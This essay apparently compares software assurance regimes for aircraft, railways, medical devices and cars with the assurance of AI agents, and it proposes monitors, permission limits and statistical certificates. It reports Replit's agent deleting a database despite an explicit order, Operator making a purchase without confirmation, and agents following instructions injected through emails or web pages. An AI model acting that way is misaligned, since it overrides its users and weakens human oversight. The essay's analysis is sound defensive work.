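An aircraft maker can spread the cost of software over every aircraft it sells. If the Level A program above costs $30 million and the manufacturer builds 1,000 aircraft, the cost is $30,000 per aircraft, and an airliner sells for tens of millions of dollars. Even 5 million lines at the same rate would add only $1.5 million to each aircraft. Airlines pay this through the purchase price and recover it from passengers. Because airlines cannot buy uncertified airliners, a manufacturer does not lose sales to competitors that skip the work.

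The same $30 million spread over 100 small aircraft would add $300,000 to the cost of each, which could be more than the aircraft is worth. A requirement that adds little to an airline's costs can therefore make flying unaffordable for a private pilot.

Taxpayers often pay for train control. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* reports about $2 billion in federal loans and grants for it, mostly for commuter lines. At the 17 commuter railways that gave GAO complete estimates, running the system made up a median of about 4% of operating costs, ranging from under 1% to 12%. Fares and state and local governments covered about 90% of those railways' operating costs before the pandemic.

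Frequent changes make the cost much harder to spread. Suppose each new version of the Level A program needs a tenth of the original work, or 15 person-years. A manufacturer that releases a version every two years needs seven or eight engineers for this work. One that releases a version every two weeks needs 390, at a cost of $78 million a year. If every version also needed a ten-month review, the second manufacturer would have about 20 newer versions waiting by the time the regulator cleared the first.

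Assurance can still be cheap compared with failure. The most quoted estimate, from an industry group called the Consortium for Information & Software Quality, is that poor software cost the United States $2.41 trillion in 2022, more than 9% of the country's economic output. This estimate is too weak to justify any particular rule, because it combines figures from many sources and includes losses to cybercrime, and nobody knows how much of the total better assurance would prevent.

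The cost of assurance is better compared with the damage from a single failure. The faulty CrowdStrike update caused estimated damage of about 180 times the $30 million in the Level A example, and checks far cheaper than Level A assurance would have caught the error.

### What AI changes

AI can now do much of the work that makes assurance expensive, but the savings depend on how much people still have to check. Faster programming alone saves little, for the same reason that the older code generators saved little.

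In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, Umer (2025) asked five chatbots for short programs that fully complied with MISRA C++, a set of coding rules for critical systems. All five chatbots broke the rules, with 13 to 67 violations in programs of 52 to 69 lines, and one program did not compile. The test used one request and models that are now old, and some violations were in example code rather than the main functions. An automatic tool found the violations, and when Umer pointed one out to ChatGPT, it corrected the line. Such mistakes are therefore cheap to find and repair.

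Tests are a larger expense, and a tool can easily produce tests that look better than they are. Heimdahl and colleagues describe experiments in which a program generated tests to satisfy coverage criteria such as MC/DC. For most of the systems, these tests found fewer faults than the same number of random tests, although for one system they did much better. The generators were not language models, but any tool that generates tests to satisfy a coverage criterion has the same problem. A company using one could meet the criterion at almost no cost but lose most of the benefit the criterion was meant to provide.

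Proof is more promising because a computer can check a proof regardless of who wrote it. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The tasks were small compared with flight software, and models have improved considerably since.

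Before these models existed, Airbus and Dassault replaced some unit tests with formal proof and received certification credit for it. Like RATP, they saved money only when the software later changed, because the first proof required engineers to write precise requirements and justify their assumptions. If AI reduces the cost of the first proof, the method becomes worthwhile for more products, especially those that change often.

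Cheaper proofs do not remove the cost of deciding what to prove. Proof took only about a quarter of the labour on the Roissy shuttle, so most of the cost would have remained even if the proofs had been free. Deciding what to prove can be difficult, as Rockwell Collins found when it analysed an autopilot requirement that its engineers considered settled. The requirement was that pressing a switch must select a mode that holds the aircraft's heading. A computer found that this did not happen if a more urgent event arrived at the same moment, or if the switch was pressed on a standby unit. The engineers had to decide whether the program or the requirement was wrong, and concluded that it was the requirement.

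DO-178C's rules on tools let regulators accept some of this evidence. An AI model can search for a proof without being qualified, as long as a qualified checker verifies the result and people confirm that the specification and assumptions are right. The model can also draft tests and traceability links if engineers review them. Removing that review would save much more, but the developer would then have to qualify the model, which is far harder than qualifying a small proof checker.

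Replacing people with automation could also let more errors through. Heimdahl and colleagues point out that skilled engineers notice other problems while doing routine work, and that nobody knows how many errors they catch this way. A company that automates the work might find out only after it has lost those checks.

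## The conditions that made these regimes workable, and which of them AI agents meet

The assurance regimes for aircraft, railways, medical devices and cars depended partly on conditions that their software standards did not create, such as the software having a narrow job. Accidents have often happened where one of these conditions was weak. Cheaper tests and proofs would therefore not make every product suitable for mandated assurance.

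Rushby, writing before the 737 MAX crashes, listed several such conditions for aviation. Few companies develop aircraft systems, and most have long experience and a safety culture, so they tend to follow the intent of a standard as well as its wording. Boeing and Airbus work closely with their suppliers, which leaves fewer gaps between systems. Airliners resemble one another and change slowly. Investigators look for the underlying causes of every accident, and committees use the lessons in later standards. Rushby did not claim to know how much of the safety record these factors explain. He worried about companies outsourcing software to firms without this tradition and supervising them less closely.

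### Functions and hazards that engineers can write down

Engineers can state exactly what a pitch limit or an interlocking has to do, because each has one narrow job. Automated driving meets this condition least well, because nobody has written a complete specification of safe driving. Even Waymo's cars, which operate only in places the company has chosen and mapped, drove past stopped school buses.

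A general-purpose agent does not meet this condition, because its developer does not know which tasks it will get. Engineers also cannot trace a learned model's behaviour to requirements as DO-178C expects. In *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, Zietsman (2026) quotes an aviation report that describes the link between requirements and behaviour as "statistical rather than deterministic".

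Zietsman, who has developed a framework for writing instructions to AI systems, proposes applying aviation's rules to those instructions instead of to the model. A regulator could require the document that governs an agent to define success, explain how to verify the output and state when the document needs revision. This would catch vague instructions, but an agent could still disobey clear ones, as Replit's agent did when it deleted Jason Lemkin's database after he had ordered it to change nothing.

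Hazards are also easier to list for a narrow function. Becker and colleagues could examine an accelerator one function at a time, whereas the designers of Uber's automated car failed to consider pedestrians outside a crossing. Rushby notes that even in aviation, many hazards come from unexpected interactions between separate systems, which is why the FAA certifies only complete aircraft or engines.

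Agents partly meet this condition. Engineers can list the worst an agent could do with each tool, such as corrupting or erasing a database it can write to. But they cannot list everything that might follow when an agent combines tools, writes new programs or gives advice that people act on.

### Slow change and experienced makers

Slow change gives committees time to keep their standards current. The committees behind DO-178 issued its first version in 1982 and have revised it only three times since. Slow change also makes past experience relevant to new products, and Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, considers that relevance the real basis of aviation's reliability.

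Downer, who studies how societies assess technology, agrees that tests and calculations cannot show that a new airliner will meet its targets. He argues that regulators' predictions have usually proved right because a new airliner closely resembles earlier ones. Regulators look at how earlier aircraft performed, check that the changes will not make the new one worse, and expect similar reliability. Manufacturers help by adopting new technology slowly. They put electronic flight controls and composite materials into airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades.

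Concorde broke with this practice. Only 14 entered service, and they had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, which Downer considers at least ten times worse than the record of conventional airliners. A single crash is weak evidence, since it is statistically compatible with a true rate as low as one in 2 million flights. But the argument does not depend on Concorde. It also explains why regulators could approve the 737 MAX as a version of a familiar aircraft and miss the part that was new.

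Medical software changes more often, and changes made after release caused most of the software recalls the FDA analysed in the 1990s. Agents change even faster, because a vendor can replace an agent's underlying model overnight. A popular agent can build up a long operating record quickly, because many copies run at once. But that record is a poor guide to how the next model will perform, since it may fail at tasks the old one handled.

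The medical device sector is also the weakest on the condition that makers be experienced. AECL relied on one programmer for the Therac-25's software, and most companies in the 2010 survey of device makers were small. AI agents meet this condition only in part. Nobody has decades of experience with them. A few companies train the leading models, but many others build agents on those models and cannot examine them as closely as Boeing can examine a supplier's work.

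Experience matters because rules leave room for judgement. The psychologist James Reason (1997) points out in *Engineering a Safety Culture* that the risk to passengers varied between airlines that flew similar aircraft with similarly trained crews. Downer argues in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that regulators could never fully write down or audit the practices behind reliable airliners. For instance, they can require more scrutiny of a new design than of a light modification, but cannot define precisely what counts as light.

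That kind of culture can also decay. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, apparently because someone had left out bolts. Downer saw this as a sign that Boeing was becoming less willing to make expensive choices for the sake of safety.

### A gate before use and a way to stop

A regulator has most influence when a company needs its permission to use or sell a product. American carmakers need no such permission from the federal government. California did require permits for driverless cars, but it suspended Cruise's only after one of the company's cars had dragged a pedestrian. A permit requirement also fails if the regulator does not understand what it is approving, as happened with MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX.

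Governments could require AI agents to be approved before they are used, but some agents would escape the requirement. A government can order a company to withdraw an agent that runs on the company's own servers, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. It is also unclear when approval should take place. The FAA examines an aircraft with all its systems installed, but customers often connect an agent to new tools after buying it, creating a system the vendor never tested.

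If a product fails after approval, it needs a safe state to enter or a trained operator to take over. Trains can stop, and aircraft have pilots, although Boeing expected too much of pilots. Cars meet this condition least well, because ordinary drivers have little training and driverless cars have no driver. *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how even a cautious response can cause harm. Cruise's software did not detect the pedestrian under the car, so the car began to pull over and dragged her 20 feet.

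An agent can usually stop safely before it acts, but stopping halfway through a set of linked payments may leave accounts inconsistent, and nobody can unsend a message that a customer has read. Most users have no training in supervising an agent, and it may act faster than they can check its actions.

### How aviation turns failures into rules

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction about their approach to Dulles airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. AOPA's *Safety through confidentiality*, an article from an American pilots' association, recounts that United Airlines had already told the FAA that its crews found such instructions confusing, but the FAA had not known what to do with the information.

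The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975 but received no reports in six months. The pilots' union said the agency that punished pilots could not also receive their reports. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System began.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report from a pilot, controller or mechanic within five working days. They may telephone the reporter for details. If the hazard is urgent, they alert whoever can correct it. They then remove everything that could identify the reporter, add selected reports to a public database and destroy the originals.

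The FAA also gives the reporter limited protection. It may still find that the reporter broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if they reported to NASA within ten days, did not act deliberately and had no violation in the previous five years. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

By the end of 2023 the system had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA cannot order repairs, but AOPA credits the reports with helping to clarify the wording of the kind of instruction that misled the TWA crew. The reports also led to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans distractions at critical stages of a flight. They are better for finding hazards than for measuring them, because their number depends partly on how willing people are to report.

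Accident investigation developed separately, after public pressure. According to *Issues in Science and Technology*, the death of a famous football coach in 1931 led the US government to publish accident reports, and a senator's death in 1935 led to an independent investigation board. Independence matters because the regulator's own decisions may have helped cause an accident, as they did with the 737 MAX.

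After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, agencies spent two years and about $40 million finding the wreckage. Investigators learned that ice had disabled the speed sensors, the autopilot had disengaged and the pilots had mistakenly held the aircraft in a stall. As a result, Airbus replaced the sensors on its A330s and A340s, and pilots at hundreds of airlines around the world had to train for high-altitude stalls.

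Car regulators lack some of these tools. Jean Bookout's Toyota had no record that could show whether its software had failed. The US regulator can order a recall of cars that share a defect, but when one company's robotaxi behaves dangerously, it cannot order every other robotaxi company to check for the same behaviour. Eight months after the Cruise crash, a Waymo car also tried to pull over after a collision, and pushed the metal barrier it had hit into five parked vehicles.

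*What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (University of North Dakota, 2025) recommends that AI companies follow aviation's approach to safety. A log of an agent's commands can be easier to study than wreckage from a crash at sea, but the vendor usually controls the log. Some failures are also hard to notice, such as a wrong figure in a long report. Blame is hard to assign when one company trains the model, another builds the agent and a customer gives it access to data. The public account of the Replit deletion came from the customer and the company, not from an independent investigator.

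### Whether the market would have done it anyway

Airlines are large repeat buyers that lose aircraft, passengers and money in a crash, so they have their own reasons to want safe software. Most car buyers cannot judge the software they are buying. For example, a test drive could not have revealed that Toyota lacked a system for tracking bugs.

If the market also rewards safety, aviation's record does not show that a mandate can overcome commercial pressure, which is a serious objection to using it as the counterexample. Aircraft manufacturers urged Congress to pass the first federal aviation safety law, in 1926, because people would not buy tickets if they associated flying with death. The economist Ian Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, cites a study of 30 common risks in which people dreaded commercial aviation most. Downer adds that manufacturers delay profitable innovations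 partly because a reputation for unreliability can be a commercial disaster. Gupta (2020), summarising a report on AI in aviation, describes a "gentle race to the top" on safety, whereas many people expect a race to the bottom among AI vendors.

Savage's own analysis contains much of the reply. Passengers want safety but cannot compare mainstream airlines, so an airline that spends more on safety cannot easily charge more for it. In American data from 1960 to 1985, an airline that had a crash lost only about 10–15% of one month's demand. In Taiwan, a crash also temporarily reduced demand for other airlines by about 5%. An airline that cuts maintenance therefore saves money immediately, may not have a crash for years, and bears only part of the loss if it does. A common minimum standard addresses this problem, because each company has a reason to economise even when the whole industry wants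 safety.

Airlines' other software shows that large, experienced buyers are not enough to make software reliable. GAO's *Commercial Aviation* (2019) found 34 failures of reservation, flight-planning and similar systems between 2015 and 2017, affecting 11 of the 12 airlines it studied. The FAA does not directly oversee these systems. Airlines had a financial reason to prevent outages, since one lasting three days cost Delta $150 million in lost revenue, according to the Associated Press (2019). The comparison with aircraft software is imperfect because these outages strand passengers but don't kill them, so airlines would tolerate more failures even under the same rules.

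Buyers can also create incentives that work against safety, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX, where the mandate failed. A congressional report quoted by AirInsight found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each 737 MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots of the previous model. CBS News reported that the total could have reached $400 million. Boeing avoided presenting MCAS as a new function, a description that might have led to that training.

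Positive train control is the clearest case of a mandate that prevailed over objections. The Federal Railroad Administration had repeatedly said that the direct safety benefits could not justify requiring it. Vantuono reports in *PTC mandate* that a railway executive told Congress the money would do more for safety elsewhere. The railways still had to install it. This shows that a law can force an unwilling industry to buy safety equipment, but not that it can make the industry write good software.

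A comparison of the four sectors suggests that a mandate works best when important buyers also want what it requires. Aircraft software has strict rules, demanding buyers and the best-documented record. In railways, RATP required stronger methods than the standard did, and its proofs found bugs that suppliers had missed. Medical devices need approval, but patients rarely choose them, and recalls of new AI devices often come early. American cars have no software mandate, and their results range from Toyota's throttle code to Waymo's low crash rate. This evidence is rough and cannot prove the point, because the sectors differ in many other ways and nobody measures their records on a common scale.

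Agents partly meet this condition. Large companies buy them and could demand evidence of safety, but corporate customers mostly choose software on function and price, as Paulus observed. Some of the harm would also fall on people who did not buy them. A mandate for agents would therefore have to work against pressure to release early, which makes MCAS and positive train control closer precedents than the ordinary record of avionics.

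### What policy could change

All four regimes developed mainly to prevent accidents, and deliberate attack undermines much of their reasoning. A fault that needs a combination of inputs that arises by chance once in a billion hours poses little risk to passengers, unless an attacker discovers the combination and can produce it at will. Agents are especially exposed because they read emails, web pages and files from strangers, and a model can treat text in them as an instruction from its user. Learning from past failures also helps less, because attackers change their methods after each repair.

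Governments could create some of the missing conditions without changing what agents do. They could set up a confidential reporting channel and an independent investigator, require vendors to keep logs, and control the release of agents that run on vendors' servers. They could make vendors keep a tested version available for a fixed period, although customers would then wait longer for improvements. Public agencies could demand evidence of safety when they buy agents, as RATP did with train control. Experience and a safety culture would take longer to develop, and a law could only encourage them.

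Agents can meet other conditions only if their job is narrow. Suppose a shop lets an agent do nothing except refund orders of up to $50, with a daily limit on the total. Engineers can specify that job and list its main hazards, such as paying the wrong person or paying twice. The agent also has a safe state, since it can pass a doubtful case to an employee. Most of these advantages disappear if the shop also gives the agent email, a web browser and permission to run programs. No policy can make it possible to list every task and hazard for such an agent, because its appeal is that customers can use it for tasks nobody listed in advance.

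The ratings below are judgements from the evidence above, and those for agents assume general use without such restrictions.

| Condition | Aircraft | Railway signalling | Medical devices | Cars (US) | General-purpose agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded function | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes for single functions; no for automated driving | No |
| Hazards that engineers can list | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly for single functions; partly for automated driving | Partly, tool by tool |
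| Slow change | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Few, experienced makers | Yes | Yes | No; many are small | Partly | Partly; few train models, many build agents |
| Gate the regulator can close | Yes | Yes | Yes for most devices of moderate or high risk | No federal gate; some states require permits for driverless cars | Partly; possible for agents on vendors' servers |
| Visible, attributable and independently investigated failures | Yes | Yes | Partly; many go unreported | Partly | Partly; logs help, but vendors usually control them |
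| Safe state or trained operator | Trained pilots | Safe state | Often both | Partly; drivers have little training | Partly; some actions are irreversible |
| Large repeat buyers who want safety | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Mostly no | Partly |

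## Assuring an AI agent: the model itself and the limits around it

To show that the shop's $50 refund agent is safe, an engineer could look for evidence in the learned model, which decides what to refund, or in the conventional software around it, which moves the money. Aircraft and railway engineers know how to assure conventional software of that kind, but they have only begun to work out how to assure a learned model.

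### Following one requirement into a learned model

Suppose the shop tries to apply DO-178C to the model, starting from a system requirement that the agent must refund every customer entitled to a refund and nobody else.

The team must first turn this into high-level software requirements. The pitch limit took two numbers. For the refund agent, the team would have to define entitlement for every message a customer might write, including one that describes a fault vaguely or combines three complaints about two orders. A team that could write these requirements would have little need for a learned model. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers on checking AI agents, gives "escalate appropriately" as an example of a goal that depends on context and cannot be stated as a fixed relation between input and output.

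The chain breaks completely at the next step, low-level requirements, which are supposed to tell a programmer exactly what to write. No programmer writes the part of an agent that makes decisions. Instead, a training program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does better on examples. Each output depends on a great many weights, which also affect many other outputs, so nobody can point to the ones that implement the rule on late parcels.

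The links also fail in the other direction. DO-178C does not allow code that serves no requirement, but a general-purpose model has abilities the shop never required, such as translating Latin and writing poems, and the shop has no dependable way to remove them.

Testers can still measure test coverage, but the result means very little. The program that runs a large language model does much the same arithmetic for every input, so a few customer messages would run nearly all of its code. Testers could reach full MC/DC without learning whether the agent follows the refund policy. If someone replaced the weights with random numbers, the agent would produce nonsense and the coverage figure would hardly change.

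A passed test is weaker evidence for an agent than for flight software, because the agent may act differently the next time. Most language models pick each word partly at random. Rabanser and colleagues switched off this randomness where the models' settings allowed, and repeated runs still gave different results. Possible causes include rounding in the arithmetic and how busy the vendor's servers are.

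Formal proof avoids some of these problems, but only for small models. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), a paper from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, describes earlier work that proved exact safety properties of the neural networks in ACAS Xu, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has about 300 neurons, the simple units that make up such a model. The method becomes impractical beyond a few thousand neurons, far fewer than a language model has. It also needs a property that engineers can state mathematically, so the shop would face its first difficulty again.

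Parts of DO-178C still apply. The team can record exactly which weights and training data it used, and it can follow the standard's ordinary process to develop the program that runs the model. This shows that the shop is running the model it tested, but not that the model makes good decisions.

### What aviation has done for narrow models

Aviation bodies have responded by replacing the broken links with different evidence. For a model that finds the runway in camera images, engineers cannot specify what a runway looks like in every image, so they specify the conditions in which the model must work, such as runway type, distance, weather and light. They then show that the training and test images cover those conditions. They cannot trace requirements to weights, so they record where the data came from, who labelled it and which version of the model it produced. Finally, they test whether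 the error rate stays below a limit.

EASA is preparing guidance and rules that take this approach. The engineering society SAE International and EUROCAE are doing the same in a joint standard they are writing, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe.

| Document | Scope | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | AI that assists people or cooperates with them | Published in March 2024 as guidance |
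| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 3 | Adds reinforcement learning, AI that reasons from explicit rules, and advanced automation | Consultation ended on 12 August 2026 |
| EASA rule proposal, NPA 2025-07 | General requirements for assurance, human factors and ethics | Published in November 2025; comments closed in March 2026; EASA had not yet responded to them in September |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Models trained on labelled examples that do not change in use, up to Level C | Draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 |

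The proposed rule would not cover most AI agents. It deals with systems that assist people or work with them, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). An agent that works unattended would fall under what EASA calls advanced automation. A second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation, according to *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (Unmanned Airspace). In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) lists large language models among the emerging technologies it wants to discuss.

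The joint standard has a narrower scope. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes a first edition limited to supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers. The presentation does not mention language models, but this limit would exclude most agents built on them, because developers usually also train those models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. The committee has left reinforcement learning to a second edition. The first edition also omits security and human factors, which both matter a great deal for an agent that reads messages from strangers.

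Even this limited draft has been hard to agree on. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, while EUROCAE lists the end of the year as its target.

The most informative limit is Level C, which means that a manufacturer cannot use the standard if the safety assessment shows that a failure could be worse than "major". The committee chose this limit to guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. After seven years of work, specialists with a strong commercial interest in using machine learning were therefore not ready to rely on it where a failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. However, the limit protects people only if the assessment is correct. Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", so a machine-learning version with the same rating would have been within the limit.

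### What reliability tests show about agents

Developers of general-purpose agents have no agreed operating conditions to test against, so they use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Most report only the share of tasks the agent completes. Rabanser and colleagues proposed twelve measures, intended to be closer to those of safety engineering, and grouped them under four properties.

| Property | What they measured | What they found |
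|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar actions in a similar order, and use similar resources | Outcomes varied in all models; agents chose similar actions but in different orders |
| Robustness | Whether success falls when tools fail, data formats change or someone rephrases the instruction | Most models coped with failed tools and new formats; many were sensitive to rephrasing |
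| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures (three measures) | Confidence matched success better in recent models, but did not always separate successes from failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | The newest models broke fewer rules; serious violations were rare |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the models between early 2024 and mid-2026. One benchmark, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and pays refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. The second benchmark, GAIA, has 165 varied tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. The agents attempted each task five times under normal conditions. Rabanser and colleagues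 then tried five rewordings of each instruction, and in another test made tools fail 20% of the time.

Reliability rose less than accuracy overall, improving moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks differ because a bounded job makes an agent easier to rely on, but they add that the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and other ways, so the comparison is not conclusive. They also used only one way of connecting each model to its tools per benchmark, and another might have given different results.

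The safety results need particular care because another language model, which could also make mistakes, judged whether the agents had broken a rule. The benchmark is also very small for measuring safety, with five attempts at each of 26 tasks, or 130 trials. Even if an agent broke no rules in any of them, its violation rate could be as high as about 2% by the 3/*T* rule. The true limit is higher, because five attempts at one task provide less information than one attempt at each of five tasks.

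These measures are useful for comparing agents and ruling out those that are plainly not ready. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a company could require minimum scores before it moves an agent from a trial to real work, with stricter requirements if nobody will review the output. They warn that developers could raise the scores without fixing the underlying faults.

### Certifying a failure rate

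Assurance needs an upper bound on how often the agent fails in use, and establishing one takes many more trials. Suppose the vendor runs the refund agent through 3,000 trials typical of its work, and every result is correct. With 95% confidence, the agent fails less than about once in 1,000 tasks. If customers give it a million tasks a day, it could still fail up to about 1,000 times a day.

The agent may fail much less often, but these trials cannot show it. To rule out more than one failure a day, the vendor would need 3 million trials without a failure and a reliable way to judge every result. A single failure in the original 3,000 trials would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6 in 1,000. A new model would need new trials, although a regulator could agree the method and pass mark beforehand, as the FDA does in its change control plans.

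Levy and Perl propose turning this kind of evidence into a formal certificate. They point out that laws such as the EU's AI Act require high-risk systems to be safe without giving a number for acceptable risk. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of variation in inputs, ε, that the system must handle. The developer would then test the system against both.

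For a car's automatic brakes, the test would work as follows:

1. The developer draws a random sample of images in which the model correctly detects a pedestrian.
2. A program makes many random variations of each image within ε, for example by adding glare or scratches on the lens.
3. For each variation, the program records how much confidence the model gives to the most likely wrong answer.
4. If these scores follow a bell curve, or do so after a standard transformation, the program uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would win.
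5. The program averages the results for all the images and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is no higher than δ.

One advantage of the scheme is that the authority has to state publicly how much risk it will accept. Another is that an outside tester can repeat the test without seeing the model's weights. In earlier work on the small ACAS Xu networks, the method's estimates were within 1% of exact results and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

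The braking example is only an illustration, though, and its target is far out of reach. Levy and Perl set δ at one in a billion per hour, the aviation figure. They calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, a general rule about averages. For a margin *t* and a probability *α* of being wrong, the number of images needed is:

*n* = ln(1/*α*) / (2*t*²)

The margin alone must be no larger than *δ*. With *t* at one in a billion and *α* at 1%, *n* is about 2.3 billion billion images. At a million images a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. The example also compares a failure rate per image with a limit per hour, although a camera produces thousands of images an hour.

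The bell curve causes a different problem, because a curve that fits most of the scores well can still be badly wrong about very rare ones. Agreement to within 1% does not show that the curve is right about one-in-a-billion events. Language models' scores often do not follow a bell curve when the variations are typing errors. Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee then fails, even though the estimates were close in one experiment. They suggest narrowing the range of inputs until the scores fit, and marking the rest as uncertified.

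All such certificates assume that the trials resemble real use. Suppose the refund agent handles ordinary requests perfectly but gets one in 20 disputed deliveries wrong. If one in 1,000 trial requests involves a disputed delivery, the agent fails once in 20,000 trials on average and has an 86% chance of passing all 3,000. If a postal strike then raises disputed deliveries to one request in ten, the same model fails once in 200 requests on average, five times the limit that the vendor reported.

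People can also change the inputs on purpose. Once customers discover that a certain complaint always wins a refund, more of them will send it. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks and say that the certified rate no longer holds if conditions of use change materially. Researchers have paid little attention to whether an agent's behaviour stays acceptable over time. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues classified, 14 were mainly about this, compared with 105 about evaluating an agent's behaviour in general.

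Statistical evidence is therefore most useful when the reliability target is modest and a separate safeguard prevents the worst outcomes, as at the Sizewell B reactor. An AI agent can also have separate safeguards.

### Monitors and the aviation precedent

Aerospace engineers have an established way to use a component they cannot fully assure. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller with a simple one. The complex controller normally runs the system because it performs better. A small monitor switches control to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could not recover.

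ASTM F3269, an industry standard, applies the same idea to aircraft under the name run-time assurance. The first edition covered drones in 2017, and a 2021 revision covers aircraft more generally. Engineers assure the monitor, the switch and the backup to the level the hazard requires. They can then use a complex function, which could be a learned model, without assuring it to that level.

The pitch limit could do this job for a learned autopilot. The aircraft must never pitch up beyond 30 degrees, so the monitor disconnects the model at 25 and a simple controller lowers the nose. The five-degree margin gives the controller time to act. If the model caused excessive pitch once in 1,000 hours, and the protection failed on one in a million of those occasions, the aircraft would exceed its limit once in a billion hours. Trials alone could show that the model caused excessive pitch no more than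 once in 1,000 hours. The protection would have to meet the stricter requirement of one failure in a million, but it is small enough for engineers to review completely and perhaps prove correct.

This arrangement works only if the monitor can check its rule. A computer can check whether pitch is above 25 degrees in far less than a second by comparing two numbers, but there is no comparable test for whether an aircraft "flies sensibly". The monitor also needs trustworthy data. If it reads the same faulty sensor as the model, both can be wrong at the same time, and the calculation above no longer holds.

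The system must also have a safe fallback. When a monitor blocks a command in an aircraft, someone or something still has to fly the plane. If the monitor intervenes too readily, the aircraft loses the benefit of the better controller and the crew may stop trusting the system.

Agents in critical industries seldom have this kind of protection. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on agents for power systems, vehicles and robots, supercomputers, and communication networks, and found that researchers in all four fields had made limited use of run-time monitoring and formal proof.

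### Limits on a refund agent

For the refund agent, the most effective limit is on its permissions. The shop does not give the agent access to its bank account. The agent can only send an order number and an amount to a small conventional program, which pays the refund if:

- the order exists, and the customer has paid for it and has not already had a refund
- the amount is no more than $50 and no more than the customer paid
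- the money goes back to the card or account that the customer used
- the day's refunds, including this one, come to no more than $5,000.

Engineers can specify and test this program, and even prove it correct, in the ways that DO-178C and the railway standards describe. If two requests arrive together, each could pass the check on the daily total before the program has recorded the other, which is the same mistake as in the interlocking example. The program must therefore handle them one at a time.

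If the program is correct, wrong refunds cannot cost the shop more than $5,000 a day, whatever the model does. Nobody has to estimate the model's failure rate to establish this limit, and it still holds if the model is replaced. The most common violation that Rabanser and colleagues found on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund. A conventional program can calculate many of those amounts from the order.

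Assuring a program of this size is affordable. At the rates in the Eurocontrol study, a 2,000-line program at Level A would take one engineer between nine months and three years. That would cost roughly $150,000 to $600,000 at the salary assumed earlier, and a $50 refund does not need Level A. This excludes the database and operating system that the program depends on, which are ordinary commercial software.

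The program cannot check whether a customer deserves a refund, so the agent could refund dishonest customers up to the daily limit and refuse honest ones without breaking any of these rules. The shop still needs trials to find out how well the agent decides, but they no longer have to rule out a disaster.

Delays and backups can make some mistakes reversible. If the program holds each refund for a day before paying it, an employee can cancel any that look odd. Other systems can keep deleted files for a month or save a copy of a database before each change. The agent must not have permission to delete the copies. Replit separated development databases from live ones for similar reasons.

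The shop could also require an employee to confirm some refunds. The payment program has to enforce this, because the model might not follow an instruction to ask first. Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The employee should see the order and amount that the payment program will use, not the agent's summary. Otherwise the check has the same weakness as the one on the Cambrian line, where the signallers' screen got its data from the software they were checking.

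Confirmation takes a lot of staff time at scale. If 1% of a million daily tasks need it and each confirmation takes two minutes, the work would occupy about 42 people for eight hours a day. People who approve thousands of correct requests also tend to stop reading them. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough alone, and asks whether the person's role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions.

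### An agent with a whole computer

The same methods protect much less when an agent can use a web browser, send email and run programs that it has written.

| | Refunds of up to $50 | Use of a whole computer |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that software can check | Order, amount, recipient and daily total | Some, such as which files and websites the agent may use |
| Largest possible loss | $5,000 a day in wrong refunds | Depends on everything the computer can reach |
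| Safe state | Leave the request to an employee | Stop and restore a saved copy, which does not undo effects elsewhere |
| Reversibility | Good until the money leaves | Good for files; poor for messages and published data |
| Effect of a new model on the limits | None | The owner may have to reconsider them, because the agent can do new things |

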